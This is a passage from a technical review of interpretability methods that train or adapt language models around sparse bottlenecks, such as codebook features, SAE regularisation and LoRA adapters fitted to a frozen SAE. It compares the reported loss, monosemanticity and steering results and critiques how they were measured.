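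On/off codes also discard a lot of information. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, while a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers holds 16,384. In a summary of their paper, Tamkin and colleagues describe the reduction as more than 100-fold. That figure is too high for the attention version of their largest model, which has 16 codebooks in each layer, one per head. Together, these can convey at most 1,456 bits, so the reduction per layer is about 11-fold.

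In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested on/off latents without changing the model. They trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input, on a language model with 135 million parameters. In one version, every active latent had a value of 1. They automatically scored 400 latents from each transcoder for interpretability. On average, on/off latents scored at least as well as graded ones, but inserting the on/off transcoders into the model raised its loss more.

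Some of the on/off latents fired extremely often without any clear meaning, one of them on more than half of all tokens, while no graded latent fired on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often each latent fired, graded latents did slightly better. They suspect that information from weak activations had moved into the very frequent latents, and that polysemanticity may be impossible to remove completely. A codebook model might not need such latents because it can adapt its weights, but in Tamkin and colleagues' one-layer language model, a few codes also fired extremely often while most fired very rarely.

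A single on/off unit can preserve part of the information in an activation. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, StefanHex replaced each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of vectors, which is similar to a codebook with $k = 1$. This explained 72–87% of the variance, while SAEs often explain more than 90%. SAEs also use more latents at a time, so information about how strongly each latent activates may account for only part of the gap.

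### A task with known features

The best evidence about polysemantic codes comes from an artificial task with features known in advance. A machine with 100 states moves at random from each state to one of 10 successors. The model receives each state as two digits, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes the six tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, the model needs the machine's current state and, halfway through the next state, that state's first digit. There are 100 states and 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it, but each of the transformer's four layers has only 128 dimensions.

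| Location of codebooks | Active codes per codebook | Loss | Valid transitions in generated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

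Tamkin and colleagues analysed the third model in the table, which has the sparsest codes but makes an invalid transition more than a third of the time. The version that nearly matches the original model uses as many active codes as the layer has dimensions.

The sparsest model had codes for individual states. For example, one code in the third MLP block fired on the 0 of state 40. A code's precision is the share of its firings that occur in its state. Each code was compared with the most precise neuron for the same state, with the neuron's threshold set so that it detected the state as often as the code did. The codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the neurons.

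This shows that many codes were close to monosemantic, but the neurons may have been a weak baseline. The team counts 128 neurons in each MLP layer, which is also the model's embedding size. This suggests that they were coordinates of the block's output rather than the hidden neurons, where the activation function is applied. Nothing encourages features to line up with those coordinates.

The team also measured how many codes were pure, meaning they fired for only one state or one combination of state and digit. Purity was very high in the first layer of this comparison but fell in later layers. The last MLP codebook had 10,000 codes, but only 247 fired on the test data. Every token has to activate one code, so some of those 247 must have responded to several of the 786 states and combinations.

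A shortage of codes can't explain this. When two combinations shared a code, the model's predictions for the next token were usually much more similar than for a random pair. The 1,000 possible transitions are spread over 686 combinations, so each combination has about 1.5 possible successors on average. Two unrelated combinations can both mean that the next digit is 9. A code that fires for both looks polysemantic if we list the states, but monosemantic if we look at what the model predicts. Merging them doesn't raise the cross-entropy, so training doesn't favor separate codes for them, even in a model with thousands of spare codes.

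To find out whether the model uses these codes, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes with those for another state and averaged the effect over 500 random transitions. Changing the state codes in the MLP layers shifted the model's predictions most of the way to those for the new state, and changing the codes for a state and digit made them almost identical to those for the new state. Changing the codes in a single MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had much less effect. With $k = 1$, however, changing the code replaces the MLP block's entire output. The test therefore shows that the codes carry the state, but not that changing a sparse code is more precise than replacing a dense vector.

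### The tradeoff in language models

The team also fine-tuned a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The table includes the number of codes active in each layer for one token, across all the layer's codebooks.

| Model | Active codes per layer | Loss (nats) | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | – | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | – | 2.72 | 46.8% |
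| 410 million, attention codebooks, $k = 8$ | 128 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410 million, attention codebooks, $k = 64$ | 1,024 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410 million, MLP codebooks, $k = 100$ | 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410 million, 16 small codebooks per MLP block, $k = 64$ | 1,024 | 2.57 | 48.5% |

The most closely studied model, with attention codebooks and $k = 8$, performs about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. The two codebook models with the lowest loss activate 1,024 codes in each layer, which is also the number of dimensions in the residual stream. No model in this table has codebooks on both its attention heads and its MLP blocks, so dense vectors still enter the residual stream in all of them.

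The drawback was smaller in a one-layer model trained on children's stories. The loss was 1.57 with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.66 with attention codebooks ($k = 8$), and 1.57 with MLP codebooks ($k = 100$).

Codebooks also made the 410-million-parameter model generate text 69% more slowly, or 51% more slowly with a fast search library. With 10,000 codes for each head, the codebooks add about 246 million parameters. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tries to avoid this extra memory use.

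Codebooks worked much better when the model's weights were trained too. In a separate comparison on Wikipedia text, the fine-tuned attention codebook model had an accuracy of 46.2%. Accuracy was 31.2% when the team froze the original model and trained only the codes, and 28.4% when they trained the codes only to reconstruct the frozen model's activations. Starting from random weights instead of a trained model gave 38.5%. The team didn't tune each version thoroughly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that fine-tuning helps a model use on/off codes. The comparison measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning made the codes more monosemantic.

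### How readable the codes are

Many codes have clear meanings. In the larger model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months after a preposition, names starting with B, and units of area. Some codes fire near a concept instead of on it. In the children's-story model, a code for fighting fired on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". Most codes in the one-layer models made sense to the team, but many in the larger models did not.

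They also compared codes with neurons on natural text. They chose codes that seemed to follow a simple pattern, such as years beginning with 2, wrote a search rule for each pattern, and looked for the neuron that matched the rule best. The codes' precision was more than 30% higher on average. They acknowledge a slight bias in favour of codes but point out that they searched all the neurons for the best match. That search doesn't remove the bias, because the rules were written to fit the codes, and a neuron with a clear meaning of its own would score badly if no rule described it. The result shows that some codes track simple patterns better than any neuron does, but it is only weak evidence of what share of codes are polysemantic.

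The team ran steering tests to check whether codes affect what the model writes. They picked codes that fired on more than half the tokens in some passage and seemed to represent its topic. While the model generated text, they replaced either one or all eight of the active codes in each relevant attention head with topic codes.

| Topic (Wikipedia model) | Generations on the topic without steering | One code replaced per head | All codes replaced |
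|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

Activating football codes led the model to continue a prompt about a war with text about the All-America Football Conference of 1946. In the children's-story model, replacing one code per head raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The published version of the paper, *Codebook Features* (2024), also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

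These changes are large, but the measure is crude. A generation counted as being about video games if it contained the word "game", which is also common in writing about football. Replacing one code per head activated 12 to 18 topic codes across the Wikipedia model, so the results don't show that any single code controls a topic. Steering also doesn't rule out polysemantic codes, since activating a code for both dragons and castles would still increase mentions of dragons.

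### Comparison with SAEs and later work

Tamkin et al. discuss how codes differ from SAE latents but did not compare the two in an experiment. Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. published their SAE results at about the same time. Since post-hoc SAE latents are also easier to interpret than neurons, the codes' advantage over neurons doesn't show that changing the model was necessary. A useful test would fit an SAE to the same model fine-tuned without codebooks and compare the SAE's latents with the codes on the same features. Tamkin et al. also didn't test whether the model's own neurons became less polysemantic.

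There appears to be no direct replication of these experiments. Some later work uses codebooks for analysis instead. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) fits a codebook to the hidden states of a frozen language model, which is closer to a post-hoc SAE. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports that "entertainment" activated one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one, an example of how finely such codes can divide a word's meaning.

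In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) kept sparse training but dropped the codebooks. They criticise codebook features for relying mainly on qualitative evidence and for slowing the model down. During training, their learned gates select $k$ units and switch off the others, and the loss combines the model's predictions with and without this restriction. The finished model runs without the gates, so it is an ordinary transformer whose neurons can be compared directly with those of a model trained without them.

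They tested this on models with about 3 million parameters trained on children's stories. In one gated model, the neurons' average automated interpretability score was 0.46, compared with 0.41 in the ordinary model. Neurons in the last four layers responded to 3–6 types of token, compared with 7–8 in the ordinary model, based on an analysis of which tokens could replace one another without changing a neuron's response. The first four layers showed no such reduction. SAEs fitted to the gated models afterwards also needed fewer active latents, 4.0 per token in the best case compared with 7.2.

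However, loss rose by 0.12 to 0.20 nats, depending on the version. Ferrao and colleagues come closer than Tamkin and colleagues to measuring whether training makes neurons less polysemantic, but their neuron results come from a single gated model and the improvement in the automated score is small. Their experiment also can't show whether codebooks would have the same effect, because the finished model has no bottleneck and its neurons can take any value.

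## Training a small transformer jointly with sparse autoencoders

In the codebook models, a stop-gradient kept the reconstruction error from changing the model's activations. Joint training removes the stop-gradient, so it also adjusts the model's weights to lower the SAE's loss. The most direct test of this is *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, in which Lai and Heimersheim trained a very small language model alongside several SAEs. They then fitted new SAEs to the trained model to see whether the model itself had become easier to decompose.

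The model uses the GPT-2 architecture, with four transformer blocks and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. *Proof-of-Concept Debugger for a Small LLM*, a later post by Lai, reports that a model of this design has 216,000 parameters. The largest codebook model was about 1,900 times bigger. The model has five SAEs, one on the embeddings and one after each block.

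### How the SAE loss reaches the model's weights

The training loss adds a penalty for each SAE to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \left( \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}^{(i)}}{\lVert X_i \rVert} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}}^{(i)} \right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}^{(i)}$ is the reconstruction error of the SAE at layer $i$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}}^{(i)}$ is its sparsity penalty. Both come from the SAE loss of Bricken and colleagues, which uses squared error and an L1 penalty. The reconstruction error is divided by $\lVert X_i \rVert$, the length of the activation vector. $N$ is the number of layers, and $\lambda_i$ controls how strongly the SAE at layer $i$ influences training.

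Later layers read the original activations, so the SAEs have no effect on the model's predictions and the cross-entropy changes only the model. The SAE terms change both the SAEs and the model. Leaving out the division by length, the gradient of one SAE's loss with respect to the activation $x$ is

$$\nabla_x = 2\,(I - J)^{\top}(x - \hat{x}) + \lambda\, W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\top} a, \qquad J = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{diag}(a)\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}$$

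where $a$ has a 1 for each active latent and a 0 for every other. The reconstruction term moves $x$ towards vectors that the SAE can rebuild, with $J$ accounting for the fact that $\hat{x}$ changes whenever $x$ does. The L1 term moves $x$ against the encoder directions of the active latents, which weakens them.

The three-latent SAE from the triangle example shows both effects. For $x = (1,\,0.2)$ only one latent is active, and the loss is 0.14 with $\lambda = 0.1$. The gradient is (0.1, 0.4), so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 moves $x$ to (0.99, 0.16) and lowers the loss to about 0.125. The second coordinate falls because the SAE can't reconstruct it, and the first falls because the L1 penalty grows with the latent's activation.

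Backpropagation then passes this gradient to every weight used to compute $x$, which includes the embeddings and all blocks before the SAE. The first block therefore receives gradients from four SAEs and the last block from only one.

If no later layer uses the second coordinate, the model can remove it without making worse predictions. If a later layer does use it, the cross-entropy gradient opposes its removal, and the outcome depends on $\lambda_i$. With a coefficient of 1, and again without the division by length, removing the coordinate completely lowers the SAE term by 0.04, so the model would lose information that reduces cross-entropy by less than 0.04 nats. A low SAE loss can therefore mean that the model now represents the same information through the dictionary, or that it no longer represents some of it.

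Rotating the residual stream and the SAEs together leaves the penalty unchanged, so it doesn't encourage features to line up with single coordinates. The penalty also doesn't apply to the neurons inside the MLP blocks. The experiment therefore tests whether SAE latents improve, and Lai and Heimersheim did not examine neurons.

### Shrinking the activations

A model can also lower the penalty by making all its activations smaller. GPT-2 applies a LayerNorm to the input of every attention and MLP layer, which undoes any change in the overall size of the residual stream. The model can therefore halve the whole stream and still compute almost exactly the same thing. The table shows how this changes the triangle SAE's loss, assuming that its latents halve too.

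| Quantity | $x = (1,\,0.2)$ | $x = (0.5,\,0.1)$ | Effect of halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.040 | 0.010 | Falls to a quarter |
| Squared error divided by length | 0.039 | 0.020 | Falls to half |
| Squared error divided by squared length | 0.038 | 0.038 | None |
| L1 penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 0.100 | 0.050 | Falls to half |

Halving the activations does not improve the decomposition, because the same latent is active and the SAE misses the same share of the vector. Lai and Heimersheim divide the reconstruction error by the length of the activations to prevent such shrinkage. With squared error, this only weakens the incentive to shrink them, since halving the activations still halves the term. Dividing by the squared length would remove the incentive from the reconstruction term, provided that the gradient also passes through the divisor.

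The L1 penalty would still fall by half, because the formula doesn't adjust it for the size of the activations. Dividing the penalty by their length as well would fix that. Holding the SAE's decoder directions at length 1 doesn't help, because the model's activations are what is shrinking.

However, uniform shrinkage can't explain the improvement in the experiment. If we halve the size of the activations and the L1 coefficient, every term in a standard SAE's loss falls to a quarter of what it was. The best SAE then has the same directions and the same active latents at half strength, and inserting it into the model raises the cross-entropy by the same amount as before. Measuring that rise across many L1 coefficients will therefore give the same tradeoff for both sizes.

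Shrinking some features more than others would probably make the regularised model look worse. The model could store one feature very weakly and amplify it in a later layer. An SAE that left out this feature would have only slightly higher squared error, but would still damage the model's predictions. This loophole is mainly a reason not to rely on the SAE losses recorded during joint training.

### Fitting new SAEs

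During joint training, Lai and Heimersheim aimed for an L0 of about 10. They then trained new SAEs with a range of settings on both the regularised models and ordinary ones, and compared how much the cross-entropy rose at each level of sparsity. They averaged the results over ten independently trained pairs of models and SAEs.

A reader asked why the original SAEs had been discarded, and suggested that an SAE trained jointly with its model might look more interpretable than it was. Lai replied that the original SAEs were "actually quite good" and that he was using them in other experiments. He had fitted new ones to show that training had changed the model's weights.

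Training new SAEs on both kinds of model is the right way to test that claim. The original SAEs and the regularised model adapted to each other during training, while the ordinary model's SAEs would be trained only on finished activations. Comparing those two groups would confound differences between the models with differences in SAE training. New SAEs are trained the same way on both, so if they do better on the regularised model, its activations must be easier to reconstruct from a sparse code, even for SAEs that didn't help shape them.

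Someone who only wants to interpret the regularised model might still be better off keeping the original SAEs. The published comparison doesn't show how much better or worse the original SAEs are than the new ones.

### Results

On average, the new SAEs did better on the regularised models at every layer, and the improvement was reliable at most layers. At layer 3, regularisation usually helped but sometimes produced worse SAEs than ordinary training, so training a single regularised model doesn't guarantee an improvement at every layer.

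Lai and Heimersheim also inserted SAEs at all layers at once and plotted the rise in cross-entropy against the total number of active latents. This is a harder test because each SAE receives activations that earlier reconstructions have distorted, so errors build up. The regularised models did better again, and Lai and Heimersheim concluded that these models' latents seemed better suited to tracing circuits.

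The combined test also addresses one weakness of joint training, which is that later layers can use information the SAEs leave out. During the test, the model runs as if it had a sparse bottleneck after every block, so the rise in cross-entropy includes the effect of losing all that information. However, the model was not trained under those conditions, and a model trained with real bottlenecks could learn to compensate for the SAEs' errors.

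The regularised models' own predictions had a slightly lower cross-entropy than those of the ordinary models after the same number of training steps at the same learning rate. Attention codebooks, by contrast, raised the loss of the 410-million-parameter model by about 0.33 nats.

The lower loss may be a consequence of the small dataset. Training went through the Shakespeare text several times, and even this small model easily overfits it, learning details that don't help with new text. Many kinds of penalty reduce overfitting. A larger model trained on much more text would overfit less, so the same penalty might raise its loss. Lai and Heimersheim say they don't know whether larger datasets would give the same result. They also found that performance gets worse if the coefficients are too large.

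Overfitting also complicates the SAE results. An ordinary model that has memorised passages of Shakespeare may have activations that are harder to reconstruct, so any penalty that reduces memorisation could make SAEs look better. Lai and Heimersheim compared the regularised models only with models trained without the SAE penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the SAE loss in particular. Weight decay would have been a useful comparison because it can change the degree of superposition in toy models.

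### An L0 of 50 in 64 dimensions

The post's main chart compares the models at an L0 of about 50, which is hardly sparse for a vector with 64 entries. Those entries already describe the vector exactly, so an SAE with 50 active latents uses only 14 fewer numbers, and one also has to record which latents are active. The same proportion in the smallest version of GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, would be 600 active latents per token.

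At this level, a good reconstruction is only weak evidence that the autoencoder has found individual features. Keeping the 50 perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most and discarding the other 14 would often reconstruct the activations well, even if every one of those directions mixed unrelated features.

The improvement could also have a simpler explanation. The SAE penalty could lead a model to use fewer of its 64 dimensions, and activations that occupy fewer dimensions are easier to reconstruct by almost any method. Running the same test with the 50 strongest directions in place of an SAE would help separate the two explanations. If the regularised model still did better by a similar margin, the improvement would not be evidence of cleaner features.

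The charts for individual layers plot the rise in cross-entropy over a range of L0 values, and the values near the training target of 10 are more informative. An L0 of 10 is a realistic goal for a model this small. In *Proof-of-Concept Debugger for a Small LLM*, SAEs on a model of the same design raised cross-entropy by less than 0.05 at each layer with about 10 active latents. Those were end-to-end SAEs, whose training takes the model's output into account, and the post doesn't mention any regularisation of the model. Joint training may therefore not be necessary for good scores at that sparsity.

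### Whether the latents were less polysemantic

Lai and Heimersheim point out that a model could improve both its L0 and its loss gap while "becoming less interpretable by combining multiple features into each SAE latent". They say they found no evidence of this while working with the latents.

That is an informal impression. They report no ratings by people who didn't know which model a latent came from, no automated interpretability scores, and no count of polysemantic latents in each kind of model. The title's claim that the models are more interpretable depends on the assumption that better SAE scores mean better interpretability.

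Merging is a greater concern in joint training than with a post-hoc SAE, which is fitted to fixed activations. A jointly trained model can change its activations to suit a merged latent. For instance, if two features have similar effects on the next character, the model could represent both with the same direction and its predictions would change little. The SAE would then need one latent instead of two, and a new SAE fitted afterwards would find the same merged direction.

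Lai's later work shows that good scores and polysemantic latents can occur together in a model of this kind. *Proof-of-Concept Debugger for a Small LLM* uses SAE latents to draw circuits for individual prompts, and describes several latents in detail:

| Latent | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| Layer 2, latent 182 | Words that start with "p", or "l" as the second letter of a word |
| Layer 3, latent 621 | The word "my" when it fires strongly; at medium strength, "y" in words that often begin with "t" or contain "h" |
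| Layer 4, latent 181 | The line break before a character's name when it fires strongly; letters within the name at medium strength |
| Layer 4, latent 116 | No clear pattern, apart from the "U" at the end of certain names |

Most of the latents in these circuits seemed to mean different things at different activation strengths. Like the SoLU neurons, many looked monosemantic at first but less so on closer inspection. Some latents had a clear meaning only in combination with others. For example, latent 182 responds to two different patterns, but when it fires together with a latent for words containing "l", the pair indicates that "l" is the second letter.

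These SAEs scored well on the measures used to judge regularisation, with an L0 of about 10 and a small loss gap. The examples show that the improvement Lai and Heimersheim measured could occur without any change in how many latents are polysemantic. Regularisation may still reduce polysemanticity, but the post doesn't compare regularised models with ordinary ones. To find out, someone would have to examine latents from both kinds of model across their whole range of activation.

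### Cost and larger models

Joint training takes a lot of computation because the SAEs have to run at every step of the model's training. The SAE for layer 3 must have had more than 600 latents, because the table includes latent 621. An SAE with 600 latents on a 64-dimensional vector has about 77,000 encoder and decoder weights, more than a third as many as the whole language model, and joint training needs an SAE for every layer. Lai and Heimersheim expect the method to be impractical except where interpretability matters most. They suggest trying it next on the smallest GPT-2, perhaps by fine-tuning instead of training from scratch.

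Lai thought his own method was less practical than the one in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), which adapts a model to a fixed SAE. But he still saw a need for a method that lets the SAE and the model influence each other, with neither frozen.

A recent architecture uses a related penalty in much larger models, though for a different purpose. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, added a memory for short sequences of tokens to transformers with 340 million and 1 billion parameters, and trained the memory and the transformer together from scratch. At two layers, the model looks up the latest one, two and three tokens in tables and retrieves a list of coefficients $z$. Each coefficient belongs to one vector $d_j$ in a shared dictionary, and the memory is their weighted sum:

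$$e = \sum_j \alpha_j\, z_j\, d_j$$

The gates $\alpha_j$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the model's current activation. After "the bank", for example, the gates could let through the parts of the memory that concern money and suppress those that concern rivers. The model then multiplies $e$ by another weight matrix, combines the product with the memories from neighbouring tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream.

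The training loss includes an L1 penalty on $z$, so that each sequence of tokens uses only a few dictionary vectors. This resembles the sparsity term of an SAE, but FactorEngram has no encoder and doesn't reconstruct the model's activations. The coefficients come from the tables and depend only on the tokens, so the gradient of the penalty updates the tables but not the transformer's own weights. The transformer adapts to the sparse memory only through the cross-entropy loss, and the rest of the residual stream stays dense.

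Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in the smaller model. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better. In the retrieval test, the model has to find a piece of information in a long text, and the table shows results for the hardest of three versions.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy on other tasks | Hardest retrieval test |
|---|---|---|---|
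| Transformer without the memory | 23.19 | 48.10% | 22.1% |
| Memory, no L1 penalty | 21.47 | 49.49% | 31.8% |
| Memory, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 21.18 | 49.43% | 43.2% |
| Memory, $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ | 21.29 | 49.82% | 58.3% |
| Memory, $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ | 23.89 | 47.77% | 17.8% |

A moderate penalty did no harm and may have helped. Retrieval improved a lot, but scores on these tests also varied a lot when the team moved the memory to different layers. Perplexity and average accuracy differed little between no penalty and a moderate one. The strongest penalty made the model worse on these measures than a transformer with no memory.

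The paper doesn't report how many coefficients are close to zero, or any measure of interpretability. A lower L1 penalty wouldn't show that the coefficients are sparse, because halving all of them and doubling the matrix that follows gives the same output with half the penalty. Weight decay may discourage this rescaling but doesn't rule it out.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the individual gates with a single gate for the whole memory, average accuracy fell from 49.82% to 48.15%, and the score on the hardest retrieval task fell from 58.3% to 9.4%. This suggests that the dictionary vectors carry information the model benefits from controlling separately. But the gates handle words with several meanings, and a dictionary vector could still contribute to the memories of many unrelated words.

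## Fine-tuning a language model around a fixed sparse autoencoder

Joint training changes a model from the start of its training, so applying it to most existing language models would take too much compute. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) instead take a trained model and a trained SAE, and make small changes to the model so that it predicts text better from the SAE's reconstructions. Their largest model has 27 billion parameters, about 125,000 times as many as the one Lai and Heimersheim trained jointly with SAEs.

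### Small changes around a frozen SAE

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a network. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0x + ABx$$

$A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is called the rank. A 2,000-by-2,000 matrix has 4 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 64,000. The adapter computes $r$ combinations of the input and changes the layer's output along at most $r$ directions, so it can make only fairly simple corrections. The version in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) also multiplies the product of $A$ and $B$ by a fixed constant.

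Chen and colleagues insert the frozen SAE into the residual stream after one of the model's layers, so that later layers receive the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$. They put adapters in the attention and MLP parts of each layer they want to adapt, and train only the adapters. The loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\, y)$$

where $y$ is the original model's probability distribution over the next token and $\hat{y}$ is the distribution from the adapted model with the SAE inserted. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The loss doesn't include the SAE's reconstruction error, a sparsity penalty or the actual next token. Because the adapters learn to match the original model's predictions, mistakes included, the result should stay close to the model that people wanted to interpret.

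Like the codebook models, the adapted model must pass information through a sparse bottleneck, but here no dense path bypasses it. The dictionary is also fixed in advance, and its latents have graded values.

With a TopK SAE, the adapters can go in any layer, because exactly $k$ latents fire regardless of the SAE's input. With a JumpReLU SAE, adapters in earlier layers could improve the predictions simply by making more latents fire. Chen and colleagues therefore adapt only the layers after a JumpReLU SAE.

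### How much of the loss gap closes

Most of the experiments used Gemma Scope, Google's collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma-2 models. After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters closed 30–55% of the loss gap. The improvement was larger for SAEs with fewer active latents or narrower dictionaries, and for larger models. Chen and colleagues suggest that these cases may have had larger gaps to begin with. Higher-rank adapters reliably did better, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped.

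A TopK SAE that the team trained for Gemma-2-2B shows what these percentages mean. It has 18,432 latents, of which 64 fire on each token. The original model's loss is 2.476 nats. Inserting the SAE raises it to about 2.60, and adapting the model brings it down to about 2.55, so the share of the gap that closes is

$$\frac{2.60 - 2.55}{2.60 - 2.476} = \frac{0.05}{0.124} \approx 40\%$$

The published losses are rounded, so the true share could be nearer 35%. The SAE lowers the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token by about 12%, or about 7% after adaptation.

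This calculation uses the original model's loss as its baseline, so any damage that adaptation did to the model's own predictions would make the method's result worse.

The adapted models also did about as well as the originals without the SAE. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points.

| Model | Original | Original with SAE | Adapted with SAE | Adapted without SAE |
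|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Adaptation recovers between a quarter and a third of the accuracy that the SAE removes, though the gain for the largest model is small enough that it could be due to chance. The loss increases on 37% of individual tokens.

Adapters in only the layer directly after the SAE achieved 88% of the loss reduction from adapters in all the later layers. Adapters placed further from the SAE helped less. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism may be reasonably simple.

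The method had its largest effect when the team inserted several SAEs at once, a setup that is useful for tracing how latents in one layer affect latents in another. The team used Llama-3.1-8B and SAEs that each had 131,072 latents, with 50 latents active at a time.

| Number of SAEs | Layers | Loss without adaptation (nats) | Loss with adaptation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
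| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | Every sixth, 6 to 30 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | Every fourth, 4 to 28 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | Every third, 3 to 30 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | Every second, 2 to 30 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

A loss of nearly 10 nats is worse than a model would get by ignoring context and predicting each token from its overall frequency. With seven SAEs, adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78, close to the 2.60 for a single SAE without adaptation. Researchers who trace circuits have often avoided this increase in loss by keeping the SAEs' reconstruction errors in the calculation, which leaves part of the circuit unexplained.

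Those circuits may be hard to interpret, because every SAE after the first receives activations from layers that the adapters may have changed. Its latents may therefore no longer respond to the same things as in the original model. Chen and colleagues report only the loss for these models and leave testing whether the circuits are more faithful to future work.

### Why the latents can stay polysemantic

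Adapters placed only after a single SAE can't change what its latents respond to, because the SAE and its input stay the same. A latent that fired for academic citations and Korean text will still fire for both, on the same tokens, so its automated interpretability score can't change either. The adapters change only how later layers use the latent.

Fine-tuning can still shrink the loss gap even if later layers cannot distinguish a latent's two meanings. For example, suppose a latent fires on two unrelated kinds of text, A in 90% of cases and B in 10%, and the next token is always either T or U. The original model correctly gives T a probability of 1% in A and 99% in B, but the SAE outputs the same vector for both, the average of the true activations. If the log-odds of T depend linearly on the activation, the original later layers assign T a probability of 2.5% given this vector. The best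 single prediction is 10.8%, the weighted average of the two original probabilities, so fine-tuning can lower the loss by moving the prediction toward it.

| Model | Probability of T in A | Probability of T in B | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 99% | 0.056 |
| SAE inserted | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.422 |
| SAE inserted, later layers adapted | 10.8% | 10.8% | 0.342 |

Adapting the later layers closes 22% of the loss gap but leaves the latent as polysemantic as before. The model's predictions are simply a better compromise between the latent's two meanings. If another latent fired only on B, the later layers could use both latents to predict correctly in each case, which would close the gap further without changing either latent.

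With a TopK SAE, adapters in earlier layers can change the activations that reach the SAE, so a latent could lose one of its meanings or gain a new one. For instance, the model might start using a rarely active latent for a second purpose if later layers could tell the two uses apart. The KL loss depends only on the predictions and doesn't favour either outcome.

Chen and colleagues tested this version on SAEBench, with rank-64 adapters in all layers of Gemma-2-2B. Two of the tests in the table measure how well latents separate concepts. Spurious correlation removal checks whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one concept disrupts the classifier for that concept.

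| Test | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, best setting | 0.372 | 0.412 |
| Spurious correlation removal, best setting | 0.448 | 0.526 |

The gain in sparse probing means that the earlier adapters affected when latents fire, because the classifier uses only the latents' activations. The best latent for a labelled concept now tracks it somewhat better, though it may still respond to other things. Automated interpretability and absorption declined very slightly, but these results are for a single SAE and have no error ranges, so the declines don't mean much.

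The team also compared how well latents steer the two models. They chose latents for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, amplified each latent's direction in the residual stream, and measured how much this raised the likelihood the model assigned to texts on the topic. They rescaled the results so that the original likelihoods ran from 0 to 100. Steering raised the likelihood of on-topic text by 0.44 to 2.50 points more in the adapted model than in the original. The difference was clearest for Donald Trump and only just distinguishable from zero for machine learning. On unrelated text, such as recipes and Arabic tweets, the two models differed little, except that the machine-learning latent raised the likelihood less in the adapted model.

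One would expect steering to improve when later layers have adapted to the SAE's output. This improvement is weak evidence about polysemanticity, because the team tested only four latents, each chosen for a topic it was known to represent. The test would reveal a latent's second meaning only if that meaning matched one of the few kinds of unrelated text.

### Fitting the SAE to the model's predictions

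End-to-end SAEs reverse the arrangement by freezing the model and training the SAE on the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the usual reconstruction error with the KL divergence:

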